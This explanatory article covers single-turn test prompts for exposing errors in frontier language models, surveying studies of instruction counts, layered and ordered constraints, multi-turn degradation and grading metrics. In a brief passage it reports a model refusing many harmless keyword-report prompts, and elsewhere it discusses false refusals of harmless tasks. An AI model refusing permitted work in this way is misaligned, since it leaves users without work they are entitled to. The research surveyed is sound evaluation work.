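# Single-turn prompts that expose errors in frontier models: long context, layered instructions, refusals and fair comparison

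## What a single-turn error test is

A single-turn error test checks a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that replies to text with text, for mistakes. The tester writes one prompt, the model gives one answer, and the tester compares it with a result worked out beforehand. The tester sends no follow-ups, corrections or hints. The prompt is always harmless. It is typically long, with several documents that may contradict each other in places and many instructions about what to do with them. The model whose errors the tester is looking for is called the target model.

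People run such tests for different reasons. People who build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, write them in bulk. Some companies pay writers for prompts that a current model gets wrong. A developer choosing a model for a product may try a few dozen prompts from their own work, and many people just post a screenshot of a failure online. They all need to know what makes a prompt hard and what one observed failure shows about the model. A screenshot is weak evidence about the model because it can fail a prompt once and pass it on the next try.

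### What goes into the prompt

Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it. A token is a short chunk of text, often a common word and sometimes part of a rarer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the answer.

The input usually consists of a system prompt, where whoever runs the application puts standing rules or background, followed by a user message containing the request. Many recent models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate working the model produces before its final answer. Changing any of these changes the test, so a failure report that gives only the user message leaves out part of what produced the failure.

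### Three kinds of error

Suppose a gardening club has a set of rules from 2023 and an amended set from 2025, and a member writes on 3 March to give up her plot. The tester puts all three documents into the prompt and asks for a reply to her. The reply must have at most 120 words, follow the newer rules wherever the two sets disagree, and give the date on which her thirty days' notice runs out. The answer could go wrong like this:

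- A broken instruction: the reply runs to 141 words.
- A false or unsupported statement: the reply thanks her for six years of membership, though no document mentions when she joined.
- A wrong inference: the reply has the thirty days and the date of her letter right, and then puts the end of the notice on 3 April instead of 2 April.

A single mistake can fall into more than one category. If the reply applies a rule from 2023, the model has broken the instruction about which rules take precedence and also misstated the club's current rule. Deciding how to count such cases before running any tests keeps a particular answer from influencing the decision.

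### Why this is not jailbreaking

An error test gives a model an unobjectionable task that its developer wants it to do, and the finding is a wrong answer. Error testing can look like jailbreaking because both involve reworking a prompt until the model does something its developer doesn't want. But a jailbreaker asks for material that the developer has trained the model to withhold, and succeeds when the model complies.

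A refusal is an answer that declines the task on safety or policy grounds. It is a result for someone checking safeguards, but it doesn't show someone looking for errors whether the model would make the error being tested. If the model declines to write to the gardener, the tester still doesn't know whether it can count thirty days from 3 March. Declining a harmless task (a false refusal) is also a defect, but it belongs on a separate line in the scores. It also makes sense to avoid subjects that might trigger a safety filter, even where an alarming topic would make a more striking puzzle.

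An abstention is an answer that the information is missing or that the task cannot be completed, for reasons other than safety. It can read much like a refusal. If neither the gardener's letter nor anything else in the prompt supplied a date, abstaining on the deadline would be correct and giving a confident date would be an error.

### The vocabulary of grading

A constraint is a requirement the answer must meet, such as the 120-word limit. That limit is a verifiable constraint because a program can check it without judgement, but "be polite" is not. A grader marks the answer against a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no items called criteria. Constraints and criteria overlap, but not every criterion is a constraint. For example, "Gives 2 April as the end of the notice" is a criterion, but the date isn't in the instructions and the model has to work it out from the documents.

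The date comes from the reference answer, which is the correct result. The tester works it out before running any model, because a fluent wrong answer may well persuade a tester who has not yet done the calculation.

Two summary figures are common. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints met, pooled over all answers, and the strict pass rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint or criterion. The two can differ widely. If a model writes twenty answers with ten constraints each and misses twenty of the two hundred constraints, its per-constraint rate is 90 percent. Its strict pass rate is zero if each answer contains one miss, but 90 percent if two answers contain all the misses. A figure of "90 percent of instructions followed" is compatible with either case, and someone who needs a letter they can send cares mostly about the strict rate.

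### One message or several

Putting everything into one message is in some ways artificial, because people often start with a vague request and fill in the details as they go. But it narrows the possible explanations for a failure. The model had every document and instruction before it started, so it cannot have gone wrong by guessing at a detail the user had not yet supplied or by relying on its own earlier attempt.

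*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much difference it makes to spread a task over several messages instead of giving it all in one. The researchers took 90 to 120 tasks of each of six types from existing benchmarks and split each task into pieces. The preprint (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 of them melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model given all of this at once has to work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the spread-out version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the rate, the target and the melting.

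A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per message, picking whichever piece fitted the conversation. Software sorted each reply into one of seven types, including refusals, clarifying questions and attempts at an answer, and graded only the attempts. In a control version, which kept the same task but removed one source of difficulty, the model received the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message. Scores on that version would also have dropped if splitting the task had lost information or made the wording worse.

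Fifteen models went through all three conditions, ten runs per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on whole prompts, and its scores out of 100 were these:

| Task | Whole prompt | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
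| Arithmetic word problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries of documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks the spread-out version cost an average of 39 percent, while the bulleted list kept 95.1 percent of the whole-prompt score. The 39 percent is a share of the original score and not a number of points. (In their introduction Laban and colleagues also describe a fall from 90 to 65, which would be a relative loss of only 28 percent. Averaging the fifteen models' results in their main table gives the 39.)

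Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one task, and unreliability as the gap between that score and the 10th percentile. Spreading the task over several turns lowered aptitude by 16 percent and raised unreliability by 112 percent. The models could often still do the task on a good run, but their bad runs got much worse. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on that attempt when the missing facts arrived.

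Splitting a task into just two messages made GPT-4o less consistent, which partly answers the objection that nobody talks to a chatbot in such small pieces. In a side experiment with 31 of the more complex tasks, the gap between its good and bad runs grew from 19 points with the whole task in one message to 49 points with the task split in two. The scoring also favoured the split condition, since a model got credit for the best of its several attempts. However, the user was simulated, every task had an analytical solution, and all of them needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about very long documents.

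The fifteen models are also old by now. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledged this concern but judged the conclusions still relevant, and gave the paper a prize at a leading machine-learning conference. Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. The loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

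The 39 percent figure is better sourced than the 33 percent one. It comes from the conference paper, which tested models up to the generation of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 33 comes from a short news item in The Decoder, which credits a post on X. The headline says "up to 33%", but the comparison with 39 only makes sense if 33 is also an average. The two figures may also use different baselines. The Decoder says the newer test compared spread-out pieces with the same pieces joined in one prompt. Measured that way, the older models lost about 36 percent, because they kept about 61 percent of their whole-prompt score when the pieces were spread out and 95 percent when they were joined. Part of the improvement from 39 to 33 may therefore come from the change of baseline.

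A gap seems to persist in newer models. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, the simulated user changed details and switched tasks as well as revealing information gradually. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent on arithmetic problems. Results on software repair varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 86 to 84 percent and GPT 5.1 from 72 to zero. Tack and colleagues attribute collapses like that one to models using up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so the zero at least partly reflects the limit.

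Researchers disagree about what the gap means. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, hold that the models have not lost any ability and are misreading what the user wants. They split the probability of a response *R*, given a conversation *C*, over the possible intentions *I* of the user:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

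The first factor is skill at carrying out a known task, and the second is success at working out which task it is. This is a handy way to see what a single-turn test is for. A complete, clearly worded prompt pushes the second factor towards one for the intended task, so that the score mostly reflects the first. (Only mostly, since a prompt with twenty interlocking instructions still takes some working out.)

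Liu and colleagues go further and claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because the user has left out information the model needs. That seems too strong. In the experiment they reanalyse, the user has supplied every piece of information by the last message, unless the model has already answered correctly. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training five small models on their own single-turn behaviour closed most of the gap, though whether this holds for much larger models is an open question.

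One complete message gives a model close to its best conditions. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather all their requirements into one instruction and start again. A failure on a single-turn test is therefore hard to blame on the conversation, but a pass doesn't show that the model will do well in a long exchange. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran list four abilities that their multi-turn benchmark measures: keeping to earlier instructions, drawing on earlier information, staying consistent with previous answers, and editing successive versions of a text reliably. A single-turn test can't measure any of these across turns. On editing, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 degraded documents by an average of 25 percent over 20 interactions, and that a model's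 performance after two interactions did not always predict its performance at the end.

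## Experiments that vary the number of instructions

Part of what makes a prompt with many constraints hard is plain arithmetic. Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and that its success on one has no bearing on its success on the others. The probability that an answer meets all *n* constraints is then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ met}) = p^n$$

A model that meets 98 percent of constraints would write a flawless answer to a prompt with 30 constraints about 55 percent of the time. If it met 95 percent and the prompt had 80 constraints, fewer than 2 answers in 100 would be flawless. For half its answers to be flawless at 80 constraints, it would need to meet about 99.1 percent of them on average.

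So a tester can make almost any model fail by lengthening the list, and the failure may reflect only a small existing error rate. A score below what the formula predicts is more informative, because it suggests that some constraints make others harder to follow.

### When constraints interfere

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) varied only the number of format constraints, attaching between one and ten to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about getting a good night's sleep. They excluded contradictory combinations and checked every constraint with a program. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results for five of their ten models, in percentages.

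| Model | Rate for a constraint alone | Rate among ten | Prediction from rate alone | Prediction from rate among ten | Actual strict pass rate at ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 92 | 66 | 43 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 54 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 72 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100 | 98 | 100 | 82 | 78 |

The prediction from the rate alone is far too optimistic. Harada and colleagues did the calculation more carefully, with a separate rate for each type of constraint. Across six models, their predictions of the strict pass rate at ten constraints were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used rates from testing each constraint alone, and by 2 points when they used rates from testing it alongside nine others.

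The formula assumes that *p* stays the same as the number of constraints increases, and that misses fall at random across the answers. In these data *p* drops, but the misses look roughly random.

Compliance with a particular constraint can drop drastically when others are added. Harada and colleagues also attached one to six style rules to 500 small Python programming problems. One rule limits every line to 79 characters. When it was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97 percent. With all five other rules present, Gemini followed it 20 percent of the time and Claude 2 percent.

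Harada and colleagues don't trace the cause, but one of the other rules is a good candidate. It requires the notice of the MIT License, a standard text that lets other people reuse the code. One line of that text has 78 characters in the usual layout, and the # sign and customary space that make it a Python comment bring it to 80.

One clash like this could account for most of the decline. If a model always fails when two particular rules out of six appear together, and each prompt draws its *k* rules at random, then the share of prompts it can still pass is

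$$1 - \frac{k(k-1)}{30}$$

For two to six rules, that gives pass rates of 93, 80, 60, 33 and 0 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual strict pass rates were 84, 67, 48, 29 and 1 percent. A decline that looks like a model failing to handle six rules could therefore come largely from one pair of rules that are hard to follow together, though these figures don't prove that the licence was to blame. GPT-4o, which was much worse than Claude on the writing tasks, still passed 68 percent of the programming problems with all six rules.

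More reasoning helped on the writing tasks. With ten constraints, o3-mini's strict pass rate rose from 53 percent at low reasoning effort to 78 percent at high effort. All of these models are old now, and the constraints were simple ones about form, with no conditions or ordered steps.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Harada's writing tasks come from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. It has 541 prompts with one to three verifiable constraints each, drawn from 25 types, such as "write more than 400 words". IFEval let researchers measure instruction following without a human or model judge, and it became a standard test. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that IFEval no longer separates the best models, which score close to perfect on it.

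A model with a near-perfect score on 25 well-known types of constraint may follow constraints in general, or it may have had a lot of practice on those 25. IFBench, a later benchmark, helps to distinguish these possibilities by adding 58 new types and keeping the types available for training separate from those in the test. Some of the new types are deliberately awkward, such as placing a keyword at an exact position or never starting two consecutive words with the same letter.

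In May 2026 Ai2, the non-profit institute behind IFBench, published scores on the test that still varied widely between companies. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 77.1 and GPT-5.5 had 75.9. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3 and 58.6, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of a broader index of ability that includes the same test. One strong model may therefore fail a prompt with an unusual format rule that another handles correctly.

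Xu and colleagues put one, two or three IFBench constraints in the same task. The test had several turns, but varying the conversation from four to ten user messages made no detectable difference. Averaged over 14 models, the strict pass rate fell from 33.4 percent with one constraint to 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three, while the per-constraint rate stayed between 33.4 and 40.1 percent. Multiplying the per-constraint rates gives predictions that are too low here. Even at 40.1 percent per constraint, it predicts a pass rate of only 16 percent for two constraints and 6 percent for three.

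Some of that gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together. Some may come from task selection, because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight attempts, which removes the hardest combinations. Misses may also cluster in the same answers. The formula is a useful baseline, but a tester can't assume they know whether its estimate will be too high or too low.

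### Hundreds of keywords, then thousands

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much higher numbers of instructions by using only the simplest kind of constraint. In its benchmark, IFScale, models must write a business report that contains every word on a list. The lists run from 10 to 500 words in steps of ten, with words taken from American companies' annual filings. A program looks for exact matches, so "accountable" doesn't count if the list has "accountability". Each of 20 models wrote five reports at every list length.

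At 500 words the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68 percent of them. GPT-4o managed 15 percent and Llama 4 Scout 7. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three shapes of decline:

- Threshold: o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more, then fell off and became erratic.
- Linear: GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost ground steadily.
- Exponential: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply from the start and levelled off at a low rate.

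These rates are all per constraint, so "almost perfect" is a generous description. At high reasoning effort, o3 included 97.8 percent of 250 required words, which means a typical report was missing five or six. By the formula, only about 4 reports in 1,000 would include them all.

Models also tended to miss more words near the end of the list than near the start. To measure this, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio generally peaked at around 150 to 200 words, then fell back towards one as models began to miss words throughout the list. The ratios for strong models on short lists are mostly noise, because these models made too few errors to show where in the list they fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, missed about eight words in total across five reports, each with a list of 100 words.

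Some of the decline at 500 keywords may have more to do with how much a model writes than with how many keywords it can keep track of. o3 produced only about 1,500 tokens with that many keywords, so roughly every third word had to be one. Its reports also became less coherent. The benchmark is somewhat forgiving, because the researchers retried any prompt that produced a bare list, a refusal or an incoherent report.

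These limits have since risen considerably. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun that puts the ceiling for newer models near 2,000 words. Arize sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI applications, and the post promotes it, so the headline deserves some caution. But Arize has published its code and data, and it first repeated the original test on three of the older models. Its results were within 3 percentage points of the original at short lengths and within about 10 at 500 words.

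The newer models scored 100 percent at 500 words, so Arize moved to a vocabulary of 10,000 words and much longer lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99 percent up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. The "ceiling near 2,000" is therefore a rough figure for a group of models whose limits differ by a factor of ten or more. At very long lengths, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many prompts that Arize had to filter the vocabulary and retry.

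The improvement at 500 words is the best-supported result, because both tests used the same prompt and vocabulary. The tests with longer lists used different words and had few runs. Arize's bill lists 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro for the entire project, including trial runs.

### Why 80 rules can be too many

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Eliav found that newer models almost never wrote a flawless answer once a prompt contained 80 rules.

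Eliav asked five models for a short essay under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest were words to include or avoid. The rules came as markdown (headings and bullets), plain text, flowing prose or a table, and either in the system prompt or in the user message. That gave 160 answers per model at each number of rules. The strict pass rates, in percent, were:

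| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Eliav describes the rate of flawless answers as zero by 80 rules for every model, but the table shows four out of 800. There were none at 120 or 160 rules.

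The format of the list made little consistent difference. The main exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose compliance at 40 rules was 18 percentage points lower when the list was in prose instead of plain text. Many of its failed answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model checking its rules. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user message raised compliance for two models, lowered it for two and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5, with changes of up to 9 points.

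Models that can fit 500 required words into a report still fail on 80 rules, partly because the two tests use different metrics. A model that follows 97 percent of 80 rules looks excellent on Arize's chart, but by the formula (0.97^80 ≈ 0.09), fewer than one in ten of its answers would follow all 80.

The metric can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model that includes 100 percent of 500 words has written flawless reports. Compounding small errors doesn't account for Eliav's figures either. Sonnet 5's strict pass rate at 10 rules implies that it followed about 99.4 percent of individual rules. At that rate, about 60 percent of its answers would be flawless with 80 rules, but none were. The models also differed, as none of Eliav's five is among the newer models in Arize's rerun.

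Eliav notes in a footnote that the collapse by 80 rules also appears when only the five fixed rules count, even though the models mostly followed those five in the 10-rule prompts. So the extra words probably disrupted the essay's length, paragraphing or ending, rather than just being forgotten. An essay with a word-count range can't grow to make room for its keywords the way a business report with no length limit can.

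Some of Eliav's prompts may also have been impossible. Eliav doesn't report checking that each set of rules can be satisfied, and an essay can fit only so many required words. Gemini 3.5 Flash's three successes show that at least some of the 80-rule prompts were possible. Eliav advises developers to redesign a prompt once it reaches roughly 40 simultaneous rules. That seems reasonable for rules like these, but the number would be different for another mixture.

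### Towards a unit of load

The number of rules in a prompt is a poor measure of difficulty if the difficulty depends heavily on which rules they are. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, makes this criticism of nearly all the earlier work. For example, a model can easily include 500 given words by copying out the list. The task is hard because the model must write a coherent report, and each added word makes that report harder to write. The number of instructions and the difficulty of the task rise together, so the results can't separate their effects.

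Kutomanov, an independent researcher, tries to keep them apart with a meaningless task. The model gets a stream of random one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and has to rewrite the stream with every "lake" changed to "stone". No rule affects any other. A program can determine the right word for every position, so it can score each replacement separately and record its place in the text and the position of its rule in the list. A model's "instruction capacity" is the number of rules it can handle while getting a chosen share of replacements right.

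GPT-4o mini is the only model whose capacity has been measured so far. From 2,958 requests and 642,430 individual replacements, Kutomanov estimates that it can follow 37 or 38 rules at 95 percent accuracy. That capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules when every word in the text needed replacing, so the number of rules alone doesn't describe the load, even in a task this simple.

Kutomanov hopes that measurements like this will eventually calibrate a measure of the load in ordinary prompts, but it is hard to say whether that will work. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and 38 word swaps may have little in common with 38 requirements for a letter. The test also deliberately removes interference between constraints, which seems to account for much of the difficulty in Harada's and Eliav's experiments.

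Mittal (2026) instead varied the load by making the underlying task harder. According to Kutomanov's summary, Mittal combined format constraints from IFEval with tasks that ranged from answering a question to solving a chain of arithmetic problems or retelling a long text. Compliance with the format constraints fell by 2 to 21 percent. It fell most for constraints on the end of the answer, by up to 50 percent, and hardly fell for prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90 and 100 percent.

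Format constraints could also reduce accuracy on the main task. One model's accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems fell from 93 to 27 percent when it had to obey one such constraint. The constraint may have left no room for writing out the working, though this is a guess. But in Harada and colleagues' Python problems, the code passed its tests about as often however many style rules they added. A tester who combines a reasoning problem with format rules should also run a control version without the rules.

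### Difficulty and bulk

Asking for more words to be included mostly makes a test prompt longer, not harder, for the strongest recent models, as long as the answer can also get longer. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o never failed to add a title, wrap its answer in quotation marks or avoid commas when that was the only constraint.

Counting was much harder for GPT-4o. It produced the right number of sentences 73 percent of the time and the right number of paragraphs 87 percent of the time, even with no other instructions to follow. Recent models are surely better at this, but IFBench scores suggest that exact control over the form of a text is still uneven.

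Constraints that compete for the same space probably add the most difficulty. A 120-word limit is easy to keep in a reply that only has to confirm a date, but it gets harder with every fact the reply must include. Constraints that apply to every line or sentence also get harder when anything else in the prompt lengthens the reply, because the model has more chances to break them.

Errors are harder to expose by changing the order of the list, because the findings on order conflict. IFScale's results suggest that a constraint near the end of a long list is more likely to fail, but Kutomanov's review cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which two small Llama models favoured the later words.

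The most reliable way to find out what a constraint contributes is to test it several times alone and several times with the others. If its success rate stays the same, it adds only one more chance of failure, which the formula already accounts for. If the rate drops, something else in the prompt is making the constraint harder to follow, and removing the other constraints one at a time should show what. It helps to first write one answer by hand that meets every constraint, because failing an impossible list isn't a model error.

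## Experiments with chained, conditional and ordered steps

The constraints in the keyword and format experiments could compete for space, but none changed what another required. A report that left out one required word still had to include the next. Layered instructions depend on one another through ordered steps, conditions, exceptions or rules of precedence, which makes these prompts harder to follow and to grade. A model that misreads a condition may carry out the wrong branch perfectly, and a grader with a flat list of criteria will then mark everything in the correct branch as missing.

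### Four ways to join constraints

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, sorted instructions by how their parts fit together. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions, which join constraints in four ways:

- Together: summarise a news story in bullet points and in at most 100 words.
- In a chain: introduce the Mona Lisa by giving its year, then the background to the work, and finally its impact.
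- By selection on a condition: describe a painting in English if it shows an animal, and otherwise in Chinese.
- Nested: decide whether a customer's comment is positive. If it is negative, find the reason, and then do one of two things depending on whether the reason is the product itself.

A grader answers yes-or-no questions about each response, and a "no" passes down to every question that depends on it. In a chain, the questions about one task depend on all those about the task before. In a selection, the questions about a branch depend on whether the model chose the correct branch. If $r_q$ is the mark for question *q* on its own (1 or 0) and $Dep(q)$ is the set of questions it depends on, the final mark is

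$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \in Dep(q)} r_p$$

The score is the share of questions that still have a "yes". With this rule, the scores agreed with people's comparisons of two answers 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent without it.

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 88 percent on constraints joined together, about 77 percent on both chains and selections, and 68 percent on instructions that combined chains and selections. Much of that drop could come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets any question right 88 percent of the time, whatever the structure, and a chain has two tasks with three questions each. The first task scores 88 percent. A question in the second task counts only if the model also got all three earlier questions right, and it gets all four right 0.88⁴ ≈ 60 percent of the time. The average is 74 percent, slightly below GPT-4's score on chains. So that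 score doesn't show that chains are harder for GPT-4 than joined constraints.

ComplexBench provides better evidence. In its two-branch instructions, the first branch was originally correct about 70 percent of the time, so a model that always took it would have looked fairly competent. Wen and colleagues rewrote the conditions to make the split more even. They then grouped versions that differed only in the condition, and counted a group as passed only if the model got everything right in every version. GPT-4 passed 14.9 percent of the groups with nested selections. This measure is harsh, but a model can't pass it by always taking the same branch.

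### When only the last step is checked

*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 chains of two to six steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. In one task, the model must make a series of edits to a short text. In another, it must obey only the commands that come with the correct password, which earlier commands may have changed. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a grader could check the last step alone, because a correct last step would show that the model had followed the whole chain.

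They also measured depth, the number of steps a model completes before its first error. On the text edits, where chains averaged four steps, GPT-4's average depth was 1.83. It got the last step right in 42.5 percent of these chains.

A correct last step does not reliably show that the earlier steps were correct. Llama 3 70B got the last step right in 18 percent of the text-editing chains, all of which had at least three steps. If every earlier step in those chains had also been right, its average depth would have been at least 0.18 × 3 = 0.54, but Chen and colleagues report 0.40. Some chains must therefore have ended correctly after a step that the grader had marked wrong. The software that extracted the answers may have missed some correct steps, which would also explain the gap. Either way, a tester should check the intermediate results too.

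### The same questions in a different order

Steps in a chain usually differ in content as well as position, which makes it hard to tell whether the order itself causes errors. In *RIFT*, Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026) varied the order and kept the content fixed. They reworded clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as ordinary questions and put between 10 and 300 of them in each prompt. An instruction after each question named the question to answer next. In sequential prompts, this was always the next question in the prompt. In jumping prompts, the model had to move ahead by a fixed number of questions, wrapping round at the end, until it had visited every question once. It had to output only its answers, listed in the order it reached the questions.

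The team, from Emory University, tested six open models on 10,000 prompts of each kind, though the abstract mentions only 10,000 evaluations. Mean accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Questions asked singly | Sequential prompts | Jumping prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 |
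| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |

Jaffe and colleagues report a loss of "up to 72%". That figure is in percentage points and compares jumping prompts with questions asked one at a time, so it includes the loss from putting many questions in one prompt. The loss from jumping alone is the gap between the last two columns, which ranges from 13 to 43 points.

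The grading also made some losses look worse than they were. If a model skips one question in a sequential prompt, every later answer is in the wrong position and is marked wrong, even if it is factually correct. Depending on the model, 33 to 60 percent of the answers marked wrong were correct answers to a different question in the same prompt.

Misalignment doesn't explain everything. In jumping prompts, nearly all the correct answers came within the first 20 or so questions. After that, models often revisited questions or wrongly concluded that they had finished. In one case, gpt-oss-20b concluded that the task was impossible and replied "Unable to comply", which looks like a refusal but had nothing to do with safety.

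The system prompt may have contributed, because it told the models never to analyse the task and to stick with their first answers. In an Emory honours thesis, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, Reicin (2026) tried prompts that gave more help with the route. These raised the share of questions that models attempted from about 21 to 90 percent, but accuracy only from about 2 to 22 percent. Models did about 17 percent better when they wrote out the route themselves than when the prompt supplied it in the same format. A tester who uses ordered steps should therefore have one criterion for finishing all the steps and another for doing them in the right order.

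### Repeating one rule until it fails

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Stanford preprint, May 2026), Dai and Fan reduced a procedure to one rule applied many times. The prompt repeats a single letter, and the model must reply with the number of letters. Each letter is one step, in which the model must add one to the count.

The test starts with sequences of around 32 letters. At each level the model gets 16 sequences, with lengths that vary by up to 20 percent either way, so it can't pass by repeating the same number. If its average error is below 5 percent of the central length, it moves on to longer sequences. Once the model fails, the test narrows down the longest length the model can handle reliably. Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants with tools switched off, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemma and Qwen.

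Accuracy dropped suddenly, rather than gradually, as the number of steps increased. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted exactly up to a certain length and then gave badly wrong answers. After accuracy dropped, models tended to reply with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 letters. All the models failed far below their advertised context limits, and reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens with little or no improvement.

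The same thing happened in a task closer to real document work. Models had to count the records in which a key matched the innermost item of a nested structure, while ignoring distractors (material that resembles the needed evidence). The best model handled 416 matches before it failed. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 mini had to do a counting task and answer a benchmark question in the same prompt. Reasoning and coding questions raised its counting error more than irrelevant code of the same length did.

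Dai and Fan conclude that the models are imitating rule-following with a limited stock of internal states. That is a broad conclusion to draw from counting, especially since the models had to reply with a single number, while most layered prompts let them write down intermediate results. But the reasoning versions could keep a tally and did only slightly better, which weakens this objection.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more gradual decline in models carrying out arithmetic procedures on two numbers. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent with 5 steps to 20 percent with 95. In many of the failures, the model gave no answer or answered before finishing the procedure. If every step had carried the same independent risk of error, 63 percent at 5 steps would imply far less than 1 percent at 95. The average may have fallen more slowly than that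 because each model fails suddenly at a different number of steps, and averaging across models smooths out the drops.

Newer models also struggle with long procedures. In *StepBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol restored the shuffled steps of a procedure to the reference order 86.8 percent of the time with two steps, but only 33.1 percent with nine or more. Most of its answers for long procedures were close to the reference order, however, and a different order isn't always wrong, because some steps can be swapped without harm. Longer procedures didn't make every task harder. Gemini 3 Flash got better at spotting an incorrect step as procedures grew, from 68.5 percent with four steps to 80.3 percent with nine or more.

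### The order in which constraints appear

The order of a flat list shouldn't matter, since the answer has to meet every constraint anyway. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, found that it does. They attached seven constraints to each of 200 tasks, in ten combinations and twelve orders, for 24,000 prompts. They judged the difficulty of each type of constraint by how often models followed it, and described each order with an index:

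$$\text{CDDI} = \frac{N_{con} - N_{dis}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*n* is the number of constraints, $N_{con}$ is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first, and $N_{dis}$ is the number with the easier one first. The index is 1 when the list runs from hardest to easiest and −1 when it runs from easiest to hardest.

Most of the six models did better with the hard constraints first. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

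| Constraint | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the answer | 28.2 | 67.1 |
| Punctuation | 23.3 | 53.1 |
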